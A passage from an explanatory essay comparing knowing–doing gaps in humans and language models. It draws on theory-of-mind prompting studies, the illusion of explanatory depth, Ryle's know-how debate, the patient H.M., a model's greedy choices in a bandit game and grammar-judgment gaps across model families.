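Gick and Holyoak's hint revealed much less than the reminder did. Printing "the general divided the army into small groups" directly above the radiation problem would be a closer equivalent. The students would still have to apply the idea to rays, but they would not have to decide which part of which story mattered.

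Gu and colleagues also tried weaker hints on three larger models. The table gives the results for two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rounded to whole percentages.

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgment | Claude 3.5, behaviour | Claude 3.5, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 67% | 25% |
| Consider everyone's mental state | 47% | 15% | 69% | 27% |
| The same, plus think about what each person is aware of | 69% | 21% | 89% | 52% |
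| Reminder of its own answer on belief | 83% | 42% | 97% | 84% |
| Think step by step | 63% | 39% | 77% | 39% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87% | 87% | 93% | 78% |
| The same, plus the reminder | 94% | 95% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction to think step by step about awareness is the closest to Gick and Holyoak's hint. It doesn't mention any character or hidden fact, so the model still has to work out who knows what and draw the conclusion. With this instruction, GPT-4o's score on judgment rose from 15% to 87%. This is better evidence of latent competence than the result with the reminder, because the model had to infer more on its own.

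Letting the model reason before answering was not enough without the hint. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o wrote out several steps about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When told to think about what each person was aware of, it recognized that the neighbour did not know. Like the students who forgot about the general, GPT-4o could use the relevant idea but didn't think of it unprompted.

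The highest scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Gu and colleagues found the best combination of prompts by trying many on the same test. They see the need for such specific guidance as a sign of fragility. That fairly describes how the models perform without help, but many of the students also needed to be told to use what they had just memorized.

### Larger models, and people

Saxena and colleagues tested only models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Gu and colleagues found the gap in a much larger model. Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, scored 98% on belief, 58% on behaviour and 10% on judgment in their tests.

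A later version of their paper adds newer models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on belief, 74% on behaviour and 66% on judgment. GPT-5 scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0%. These scores imply that when GPT-5 got the belief right, it still got the behaviour wrong at least about 35% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so we can't use these scores to determine whether its current models have the gap.

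Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three types of question more consistently than models did. Some of this difference comes from how they built the test. Of the 3,600 stories they generated, they kept only the 1,147 for which three annotators all agreed, among other things, that the expected behaviour was likely for someone unaware of the hidden fact. People were therefore bound to do well on the behaviour questions. Still, probably few adults would say that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then expect her to report it.

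On other tasks, people do fail to use what they know about someone else's point of view. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes between inferring what another person knows, storing that information and using it. In one laboratory task, participants make many errors when they have to take into account that a "director" can't see some of the objects that they can see.

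## People who overrate how well they can explain everyday devices

Hints help people recall knowledge they have, but people can also be wrong about whether they have it. Most adults use zippers and locks every day and would say they know how these work until asked for the details. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

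### Rate, explain and rate again

In the original procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, adds that the training used a crossbow to illustrate a low, a middling and a high level of understanding. A 7 stands for a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 for little more than a vague image, as Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* puts it. The participants then went through these steps:

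1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated themselves again.
3. They answered a question that requires an understanding of the mechanism. For a helicopter, such a question might be how it goes from hovering to flying forward.
4. They read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

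People rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for facts such as national capitals, stories such as movie plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who is generally overconfident should overrate all of these, so the illusion seems specific to explanations of how things work.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overrate their explanations. People can work out part of a mechanism while looking at a device, and mistake what they see for what they already know. They may also confuse knowing what a part does with knowing how it does it. It is much harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether you have recalled the capital of France, so people don't notice the gaps in their explanations. And people often retell movies and follow recipes but rarely have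 to explain how a lock works, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Everyday language may add to the confusion between knowing how to use a device and knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who hears the same question in an experiment may rate how well they can operate the device instead of how well they can explain it.

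A different explanation is that people do not separate their own knowledge from other people's. In experiments Wilson describes, people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that search engines and AI could strengthen the illusion in the same way, because people feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

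### Replications, and a complication

In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated the basic effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. They expected people who feel powerful to show the effect more strongly, but power made little difference. Other researchers have found the same effect for political policies, economic issues and mental disorders.

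The size and meaning of this fall in ratings are less certain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments in which people rated their understanding of six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people, the average rating of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale. The average rating of the five devices they had not explained also fell, from 3.99 to 3.45.

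The next two experiments added a control group that typed a description of a bedroom instead of an explanation. The second experiment used only devices, while the third also included natural phenomena and economic questions.

| Experiment | Item rated | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | The one explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Second | Those not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
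| Second | Any, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Third | The one explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Third | Those not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Third | Any, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of the item they explained fell by 0.17 points more than the control group's ratings in the second experiment, and by 0.06 points more in the third. The 0.06-point difference could easily be chance. Meyers and colleagues also note that the groups were uneven (119 people explained something in the third experiment and 145 copied text), which suggests that some people dropped out when they saw they had to write an explanation.

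If explaining how a zipper works also makes people less sure how snow forms, then the usual account, that explaining reveals the particular steps they are missing, is incomplete. They may be losing confidence in their knowledge generally, in which case the drop in their confidence about the zipper does not measure how much of it they failed to explain.

Wilson objects that people who re-rate everything on one page may compare the items with each other, whereas people in the 2002 study re-rated each item right after explaining it. Wilson had people explain six devices and re-rate twelve, and ratings again fell more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. In a second experiment, people went through the procedure twice, a week apart. Part of the first drop in their ratings lasted until the second session, when the ratings fell again by a larger amount.

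Wilson also mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of ratings that are extreme by chance to be less extreme the next time. But this raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it can't lower a whole group's average unless the researchers chose items that people had rated unusually high.

### Bicycles that could not work

A fall in ratings doesn't show which rating was right. Someone might understand a zipper reasonably well, struggle to explain it, and then rate their understanding too low. To find out, researchers have to test the knowledge itself.

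The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's understanding of bicycles in a 2006 study. Participants added the missing parts to a sketch of a bicycle and also picked the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of drawings, so poor drawing skills can't explain all their mistakes. Many got the basics wrong. Some thought the chain went around both wheels, which would make it twist whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Others joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible. Bicycle experts made fewer mistakes but still made some, as did people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test.

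Most people who make these mistakes have seen thousands of bicycles, and many can ride one. Riders don't need to know where the chain goes, and if they ever do, they can look at the bicycle.

### Confidence, explanation and use

The illusion of explanatory depth is overconfidence in one's ability to explain something, whereas a knowing–doing gap is a failure to apply what one can explain. Someone who zips up a coat every morning may overrate how well they can explain the zipper, but they can still use it. GPT-4o had the opposite problem when it explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it. Studies of zippers and bicycles therefore can't serve as a human baseline for the potemkin benchmark.

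These findings affect how we interpret the benchmark, which relies on its designers' judgment that people who can define a concept would not make certain errors. Few of us would have guessed that a cyclist would put the chain around both wheels. If people misjudge what they themselves understand, they may also misjudge which errors other people would make.

Models can also succeed at something and explain it badly, as people do with zippers. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and for training a machine-learning model. The models also gave reasons for their choices. On the compiler task, their rate of successful choices was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. The gap was reversed on the training task, where correct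 explanations were more common by 30 points.

Chacón Sartori relates this difference to how much of the relevant information a model can observe, which is little for the compiler and much more for training. An explanation counts as correct if the mechanism it gives matches changes in the measurements. But when the measurements capture few of the causes, a true explanation may not match any change in them, so the compiler result may partly reflect how hard explanations are to check. With only two tasks, it is also difficult to separate the effect of observability from other differences between compilers and training.

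### What models predict about themselves

In a direct counterpart of the 2002 experiment, a model would rate its understanding of a zipper, explain how it works, and rate its understanding again. No such test appears to exist yet, and it might not reveal much because models usually explain zippers well. A better test would use something models are accused of doing badly. For example, a model would rate how well it can write slant rhymes, write several, and rate itself again in the same conversation. The test would also cover facts and procedures for comparison. In control conversations, the model would do some unrelated copying between ratings, because people's ratings fall a little even after that.

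Researchers have studied the first half of this, comparing a model's rating of itself with its results. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted above chance whether their answers would be right, and other work that found models systematically overconfident. Its own benchmark covers 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

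In one experiment, the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of answering correctly on tasks that each combined two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%, so each overestimated its accuracy by at least 19 percentage points.

This is the clearest evidence of overconfidence in the study. Wang also had models bet between 1 and 10 points on their answers, winning the points if they were right and losing them if they were wrong. If the chance of being right is *p*, a bet of *w* points wins on average

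*w*(2*p* − 1)

This is largest at *w* = 10 whenever *p* is above one half. A model that is 55% sure should therefore bet as much as one that is 99% sure, so a high bet doesn't show overconfidence. Wang acknowledges that the betting rule is not ideal, but also treats what the study calls the MIRROR gap as overconfidence. This gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and when it doesn't, so it can't be negative and doesn't involve confidence.

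### Acting on self-knowledge

Wang's main claim is that models do not act on what they know about themselves. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and called a subject weak if the model's score in it was below that model's median. The models then did tasks with two parts, each from a different subject. For each part, a model could answer by itself, use a tool or hand the part over. Wang calculated the share of weak-subject parts that the model answered by itself and got wrong.

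| What the model had to go on | Answered alone and wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its record | 60.0% |
| Its own scores | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction about using them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that made the decision | 14.3% |

Wang writes elsewhere in the paper that models fail to act on their self-knowledge in 56.2% of weak-subject cases. That figure is for the same condition as the first row, but the rates listed for the 16 models average about 65.5%, so the exact rate is uncertain, though certainly large.

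It is less clear that the failures involve self-knowledge. The label "weak" is based on Wang's records of the model's accuracy, not on the model's own estimates. A model may answer alone because it overestimates its accuracy in the subject, which would be a lack of self-knowledge rather than a failure to use it. A model that never hands anything over and gets 40% of the parts right would also score 60%. To measure a conditional failure rate, we would count only the parts that the model had predicted it would get wrong.

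The second row is better evidence of a knowing-doing gap, because the models could see their scores and still went wrong just as often. Telling them what to do with the scores helped somewhat. The large drop in the last row is partly due to the design, since a model can't fail at weak subjects that a program has taken away from it.

Wang summarizes the gap in a Knowing-Doing Index:

index = MIRROR gap − (1 − share answered alone and wrong)

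The more sensibly a model acts, the more negative its index. Suppose two models each have a MIRROR gap of 0.2. One gets every weak-subject part wrong on its own and scores 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. The other never gets one wrong on its own and scores 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. So although 13 of the 16 models have a negative value, this is not evidence that they have a gap between knowing and doing. Wang reads a negative value as a sign that a model "knows better than it acts", but treats the index as secondary and rests the main argument on the four conditions in the table.

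The study's human baseline is small, with only twenty people. On average, they answered 0% of the parts in their weak subjects alone and wrong, compared with 38.7% for the best model. However, they also scored near the maximum on the earlier questions meant to identify weak subjects, and someone with no real weaknesses can answer everything alone without making mistakes. A fair test of whether people act on self-knowledge would need questions that they often get wrong.

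Even then, it would test something different from the zipper experiments. People who lower their rating after a failed explanation have changed their opinion of themselves, but they might not call a locksmith any sooner. Wang's question about models concerned that kind of change in behavior.

### Whether a self-rating measures a feeling of understanding

When people rate their understanding of a zipper, they presumably rely on a feeling of how well they know it. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that nothing like this happens in a model. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to the parameters or training data that produced the answer, so it can't report on them. The same argument would apply if the model rated its understanding from 1 to 7.

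Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was, but that answer had no more authority than the original citation.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that people are in the same position as models, because whatever process produces a person's explanations has just as little access to the workings of the brain. Sarkar agrees that people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurons, but the two disagree about whether a model's self-report must reflect its mechanism to be worth anything.

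The human studies support a low standard here. People rate their own understanding higher when they hear that scientists understand something, and lower after they fail to explain something else. Their ratings may also depend on appearances. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their knowledge of inflation more than their knowledge of the stock market, apparently because knowing about inflation seems more desirable. A rating that changes for these reasons is a judgment based on various cues, some misleading, rather than a direct reading of what someone knows. A model could make that sort of judgment without any feeling.

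Sarkar still identifies a real risk that a model could produce plausible ratings that have nothing to do with its own abilities. Its training data includes a great deal about which questions people find hard and how confident an expert should sound, and it could base its ratings on that. Above-chance predictions don't rule this out, since anyone can predict that a model will do better on easy questions than on hard ones.

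One way to check whether a model's ratings of itself contain special self-knowledge is to have a second model, with the same general knowledge, predict the first model's results. If the second model's predictions are at least as accurate as the first model's, the ratings contain no such knowledge. The same check works for people. A stranger who knows only that most adults can't explain a zipper might predict how well someone will explain it more accurately than that person's own first rating does.

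## Knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it

Many people know how to use a zipper without knowing that its slider pushes two rows of teeth together. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction between knowing how and knowing that famous. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts, and he developed the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

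If Ryle is right, we should expect a gap between knowing and doing whenever someone has learned a rule but not the skill of using it. Otherwise, someone with such a gap either lacks a fact or knows it in the wrong way.

### Ryle's regress

The people Ryle calls intellectualists hold that acting intelligently means considering a truth or a rule and then doing what it says. Ryle imagines a clever chess player teaching a weak one every rule and tactical maxim. The weak player could recite them all and still play badly. An intellectualist might reply that the weak player would do better by considering the right maxim at the right moment, but the player may not think of it then, or may not see how it applies. The students who had memorized the story of the general and the fortress failed in both ways.

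Ryle's main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player can pick a maxim that doesn't fit the position.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, the person must therefore first consider another rule, about which rules to consider.
4. Considering that rule also takes intelligence and so requires a further rule, and so on without end.
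5. No one could ever begin to act intelligently. But people do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it and no one has any to lend. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point about instruction manuals. If every skill required instructions, people would need more instructions to apply the ones they had, so people must exercise some skills without guidance.

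Ryle also adapts a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this, recites it along with the premises, and still doesn't see it. Adding more truths of this sort doesn't help, because the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason".

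### Knowing a fact in a practical way

Intellectualists reply that the regress never starts, because people can use a fact without considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of someone who automatically turns the doorknob when leaving a room. The person acts on the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without having that thought.

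Some philosophers have restated the regress argument without the premise that people consider rules before acting. They point out that using the right fact at the right moment is also something people can do well or badly. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, answers a similar argument by saying that if using a fact requires a further skill, then using a skill should too, and Ryle would face the same regress. Ryle's argument is therefore strong against the view that people consult a rule before every intelligent act, but weaker against the view that skills consist of facts that people use automatically.

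Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defend the latter kind of view. They rely partly on grammar. To know where to find a newspaper is to know a fact that answers the question "where?", so to know how to ride a bicycle should be to know a fact that answers the question "how?". On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if

- there is some way *w* such that Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
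- she thinks of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but the beginner might still be unable to swim.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. For example, a man can believe that someone he sees has burning pants without realizing that he is looking at himself. If he does realize it, he still believes the same thing about the same person, but he thinks of that person in a new way and will probably act differently. Stanley and Williamson hold that the beginner and the swimmer likewise know the same fact, but only the swimmer knows it in a practical way.

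The main objection is that this practical way of thinking is unclear. If we can explain it only as the way people think of an activity when they know how to do it, the analysis is circular. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, doesn't think existing versions of this objection succeed, but argues that intellectualists may have the order of explanation backwards. A pianist can think of a difficult passage as "these movements" because she knows how to play it. Intellectualists need her to know how to play it partly because she can think of it this way, and Glick finds no argument for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that people could think of a fact in the right way or the wrong way, which could restart the regress.

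The philosopher Carlotta Pavese offers a more definite account, modelled on computer programs. A system represents a task practically when it breaks the task down into steps it can already carry out. On this account, anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to do it, which early intellectualists denied.

### What each view implies about a knowing–doing gap

Ryle would say that the chess player who recites maxims and plays badly knows the maxims but lacks a skill, and that practice and correction will help more than further facts. But Ryle also distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". If someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley, Ryle thinks we would say that this person no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Ryle can therefore agree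 with teachers who say that students who recite Newton's third law and misjudge the truck don't really know the law.

Intellectualists would say that the chess player lacks some fact about how to choose moves, or knows it only as the beginner knows about swimming. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) holds that knowledge of facts bears directly on action and is not inherently contemplative. On this view, a gap between knowing and doing shows that the person's knowledge is incomplete.

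On some views, people can also know how to do something they are unable to do. A pianist who loses both arms may still know how to play. Ryle's supporters can accept this too, by distinguishing having a general ability from being able to use it now. Failing to apply a rule is therefore evidence that someone lacks know-how only if nothing else prevented them from applying it. GPT-5.2, for example, misread the drawing of the drone but correctly applied the physics of relative motion to what it had described.

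### A patient who improved without remembering

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man known as H.M. to reduce his epileptic seizures. Afterward H.M. could hold new information for a few minutes but could not form lasting memories of facts or events. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) uses this case as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson.

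In one test, H.M. drew a line between two outlines of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he didn't remember doing it before. He also improved at keeping a stylus on a moving target, and in later studies he retained such skills for as long as a year. But after 80 attempts at a maze he explored by touch, he still hadn't learned the correct sequence of ten turns, although he had become faster.

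Bzdak argues that H.M. knew how to do these tasks but did not know, of any way of doing them, that it was a way for him to do them. If so, Stanley and Williamson's analysis is false. Intellectualists reply that H.M. needed instructions at the start of each session and couldn't have done the tasks intentionally without them. They conclude that he relied on facts, though he soon forgot them.

This reply explains how H.M. could begin the task but not why he improved, since he needed the instructions on every day of the test. Something lasting had changed that he could not put into words. An intellectualist could still call this change knowledge of a fact. Stanley says that a boxer who can only re-enact a technique and say "This is the way I fight" knows that this is the way he fights, and H.M. could perhaps have said the same while drawing. But then a person could know a fact without being able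 to recall or recognize it later, which makes knowing a fact much more like what Ryle meant by knowing how.

H.M. could do more than he could state, as could the market children who calculated change correctly but failed school arithmetic. The chess player who recites maxims he can't apply has the opposite gap.

### Practice and instruction in a simulated factory

In 1984, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent reported experiments that produced both gaps in healthy adults. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory and chose the size of the workforce in each round to reach a target output. With workforce and output both on a scale from 1 to 12, the computer calculated

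new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + *e*

where *e* was randomly −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the random part, a workforce of 7 raises output from 6 to 8, but the same workforce in the next round brings it back down to 6. This makes the rule hard to guess from watching the factory.

| Training | Control of the factory | Answers to questions about it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Improved | No improvement |
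| Verbal instruction | No improvement | Improved |

Instruction did improve control when participants also had to think aloud as they worked. This suggests they had learned something usable but did not use it unprompted, much as the students given the general's story needed a hint to apply it.

### What a double dissociation can establish

H.M.'s results are a single dissociation, meaning that one person does well on one task and badly on another. By itself, this may just mean that one task is easier. Perhaps a single damaged memory system works well enough for mirror drawing but not for recalling yesterday's session.

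In a double dissociation, one person or group does better on the first of two tasks and another does better on the second. This rules out difficulty as the explanation. Suppose performance on both tasks depends on a single ability, and having more of it never makes anyone worse. The people who practised ran the factory better than the people who received instruction, so they must have more of this ability and should do at least as well on the questions. But they did worse, so no single ability can explain both results. Bzdak notes that neuropsychologists have found a double dissociation between skill learning and recall, which the brain scientists Neal Cohen and Howard Eichenbaum call strong evidence for distinct processes or systems.

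However, ruling out one general ability doesn't prove that there are two systems. If one student studies only chapter 3 and another only chapter 4, each will do better on the chapter they studied, but that wouldn't show that the brain has a separate memory for each chapter. Practice in the factory may have taught people which workforce size had succeeded in situations they had met, while the questions were about other situations. Both kinds of knowledge could be in the same system.

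Chance can also produce a double dissociation. If two people are about equally good at both tasks, random errors will sometimes put one ahead on the first task and the other ahead on the second. A researcher who searches many patients for contrasting pairs is likely to find some.

### A model that calculates one choice and makes another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests for a knowing–doing gap with a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives random rewards whose average the player doesn't know. The player has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that may be better.

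A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button a bonus for being little tried. In a common form, the value of a button is

*m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *m* is its average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses, the player has tried red 15 times with an average reward of 0.5, and blue 5 times with an average of 0.4. Red has a value of 1.13 and blue 1.49, so the player should press blue. A button that no one has pressed has an unlimited bonus, so the rule tries it first.

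Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 rounds each. It calculated the correct button in 87% of rounds. But in those rounds, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried.

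It isn't entirely clear whether the 21% and 58% are shares of the rounds with correct calculations or of all rounds. The failure rate among rounds with correct calculations is very high either way, at 79% (100 − 21) on the first reading and 76% ((87 − 21)/87) on the second. The study's introduction gives the share of greedy choices as 64%, which doesn't quite fit either reading.

Difficulty retrieving the rule can't explain this gap, because the model had just written out the rule and the values. The errors are also less general than the rates suggest. The greedy errors were failures to try something new, because the best button overall can differ from the best one already tried only if the best overall is still untried. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB rule. The model could therefore act sensibly on familiar buttons,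 but it avoided unfamiliar ones even when it had calculated that one was the best choice.

Ryle describes something similar in himself. While filling and lighting his pipe, he would often persuade himself to smoke less. But a smoker acts on a craving, and a model may just have a strong tendency to repeat text in its context. Up to 96% of the time, Gemma2 2B, a much smaller version, chose the button that had appeared most often, even when its rewards were low. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from training on existing text. The larger model mostly lacked it, so the habit can't fully explain that model's greedy choices.

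Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B versions with rewards for good choices, which made them explore more and play better. But they measured the gap itself in the 27B version, so the improvement doesn't directly show that training narrowed the gap. They also tested no human players, so we don't know how often people who had just calculated the right button would press another.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in small models that search scientific papers for answers. A model may correctly state that the answer is probably in a different section and then repeat the same search. The remedy is to have the model write a plan before it acts, and to reward the plan and its execution separately during training. This made the models more efficient without reducing accuracy. This result is consistent with a gap between planning and acting, but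 better searching could also explain it.

### Grammar that models follow but misjudge

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) reported a gap in the other direction. They tested six model families on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains".

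They tested each model in two ways. The direct test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, and counts the model as right if the grammatical one is more probable. The explicit test shows the model both sentences and asks which is correct. Chen and Jumelet call the difference the inarticulate gap:

gap = accuracy on the direct test − accuracy on the explicit test

The table gives the results for the largest chat version in each family. Guessing would score 50%.

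| Model | Direct | Explicit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The gap implies that, of the pairs Llama 3 got right on the direct test, it got at least 28% wrong when asked. The true share may be higher, because any pairs it got right only when asked would shrink the gap.

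The two smallest models in the table have the two largest gaps. The gap also shrinks with size within the Gemma 3 family, where it fell from 22.8 points in the smallest version to 3.8 in the largest for the languages with the most text on the web. Small models may have trouble with the question format rather than with putting their grammatical knowledge into words. Chen and Jumelet also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may underestimate how well the models could answer if they reasoned first.

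Gemma 4's gap is reversed mostly because its direct score fell. Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, Gemma 4 scored 85.6% on the direct test and 84.4% on the explicit one. The training lowered its direct score by 9.5 points and its explicit score by 2.1. Afterward, it wrongly assigned a higher probability to "remains" in the sentence about details, which it had previously got right.

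Llama 3 and Gemma 4 form a double dissociation: Llama 3 is better on the direct test by 3 points, and Gemma 4 is better on the explicit test by 25. A single grammatical ability therefore can't explain both sets of scores. But this doesn't show that either model has separate systems for using grammar and judging it, because the models were trained differently, and training can change two scores by different amounts even if the same parts of a model produce both.

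### How native speakers compare

Ryle says we follow the rules of grammar as good chess players follow tactical principles, without thinking of them. Someone who would never write "many details remains" may have no idea what subject–verb agreement is. So native speakers seem like a natural human counterpart to models with an inarticulate gap.

However, most adult speakers could easily say which of those two sentences is right, even if they couldn't state the rule. Chen and Jumelet did not ask the models to state it. A model that prefers the right sentence and then picks the wrong one fails at a step that people usually find easy, at least for simple sentences in their own language. No native speakers took the same tests, so we can't measure the difference.

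People also make agreement errors that they would recognize if asked. They may say "the key to the cabinets are missing" because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. Gemma 4's errors don't follow this pattern. Of the 43 English pairs it got right before its chatbot training and wrong afterward, 37 had no misleading noun between subject and verb.

### When stating and doing are both text

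The philosophers in this debate wrote mainly about people, but their arguments can also help answer whether the distinction between knowing that and knowing how applies to language models. The distinction may be harder to see in a model that defines a haiku and then writes a bad one than in a person who recites the rules of swimming and then sinks, because the model produces text both times.

Ryle's examples suggest that the distinction carries over. In one, a pupil accepts every rule of inference but can't draw the conclusion, which is a purely intellectual failure. Ryle also says that skill at arguing is the ability to argue validly, not a readiness to quote Aristotle, and people do both in words. Stating a rule and following it differ in what makes them correct. A definition of a haiku is correct if it describes haikus accurately, while a haiku has to have the right number of syllables.

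Glick likewise notes that some know-how, such as knowing how to solve a puzzle or do a calculation, involves no bodily movement. Pavese's account of practical knowledge seems even easier to apply to a model, since it uses programs as its example. A model could have a representation of the rule for haikus that lets it recite the rule, but lack one that breaks writing a haiku into steps it can carry out.

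Ryle's distinction between training and drill counts against attributing know-how to models. A circus seal learns complicated tricks by drill and performs them out of blind habit. Someone with a skill can judge their own performance and learn to correct mistakes. If models produce haikus the way the seal performs tricks, Ryle would not call that knowing how. But models could in principle judge and correct their own work, and some do part of this. GPT-4o, for example, recognized that its own lines didn't rhyme.

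Philosophers on both sides also connect know-how with intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates how she unconsciously taps her cigarette pack. Susie reliably annoys Joe, but she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she doesn't do it intentionally. If models have no intentions, by this standard Llama 3's preference for grammatical sentences isn't know-how, however accurate it is.

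The gaps exist whether or not models have intentions, which is a separate dispute. Gemma2 27B calculated that one button was best but pressed another, regardless of whether we say it knew how to play. Someone who denies that models have know-how can describe this as a mismatch between two outputs and still compare how often models and people produce it.

Models can also now do more than produce text for someone to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "harness", the software around a model that can carry out its commands, such as running code or searching the web, and return the results. In the button game, a short program searched the model's answer for the word "ACTION" and pressed the button named after it. The model therefore acted by writing a colour's name after that word, rather than by mentioning the colour in a statement in its calculations. If the program found no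 valid button, it pressed one at random, so some wrong presses may not have been the model's choice. People can also act through words. A chess player who calls out moves for someone else to make is still playing chess, and can still break a maxim they have just recited.

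## People and 46 language models on the same everyday reasoning problems

Most tests of models so far had no human group, or only a small one. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 433 short problems about everyday situations to 142 people and to language models (25 in the June 2026 version of the study and 46 in the October version). This is the closest thing yet to a matched test of people and models, although neither had to state a rule.

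Each problem describes a small scene with a blank and two possible completions. Some go from cause to outcome. For example, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Others go from outcome to cause: the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, so it was either on the table or on the stove. The problems fall into 11 categories, which cover changes in the state or position of objects, directions such as left and right, and compass directions.

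People chose the right completion 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%.

### Which problems were hard

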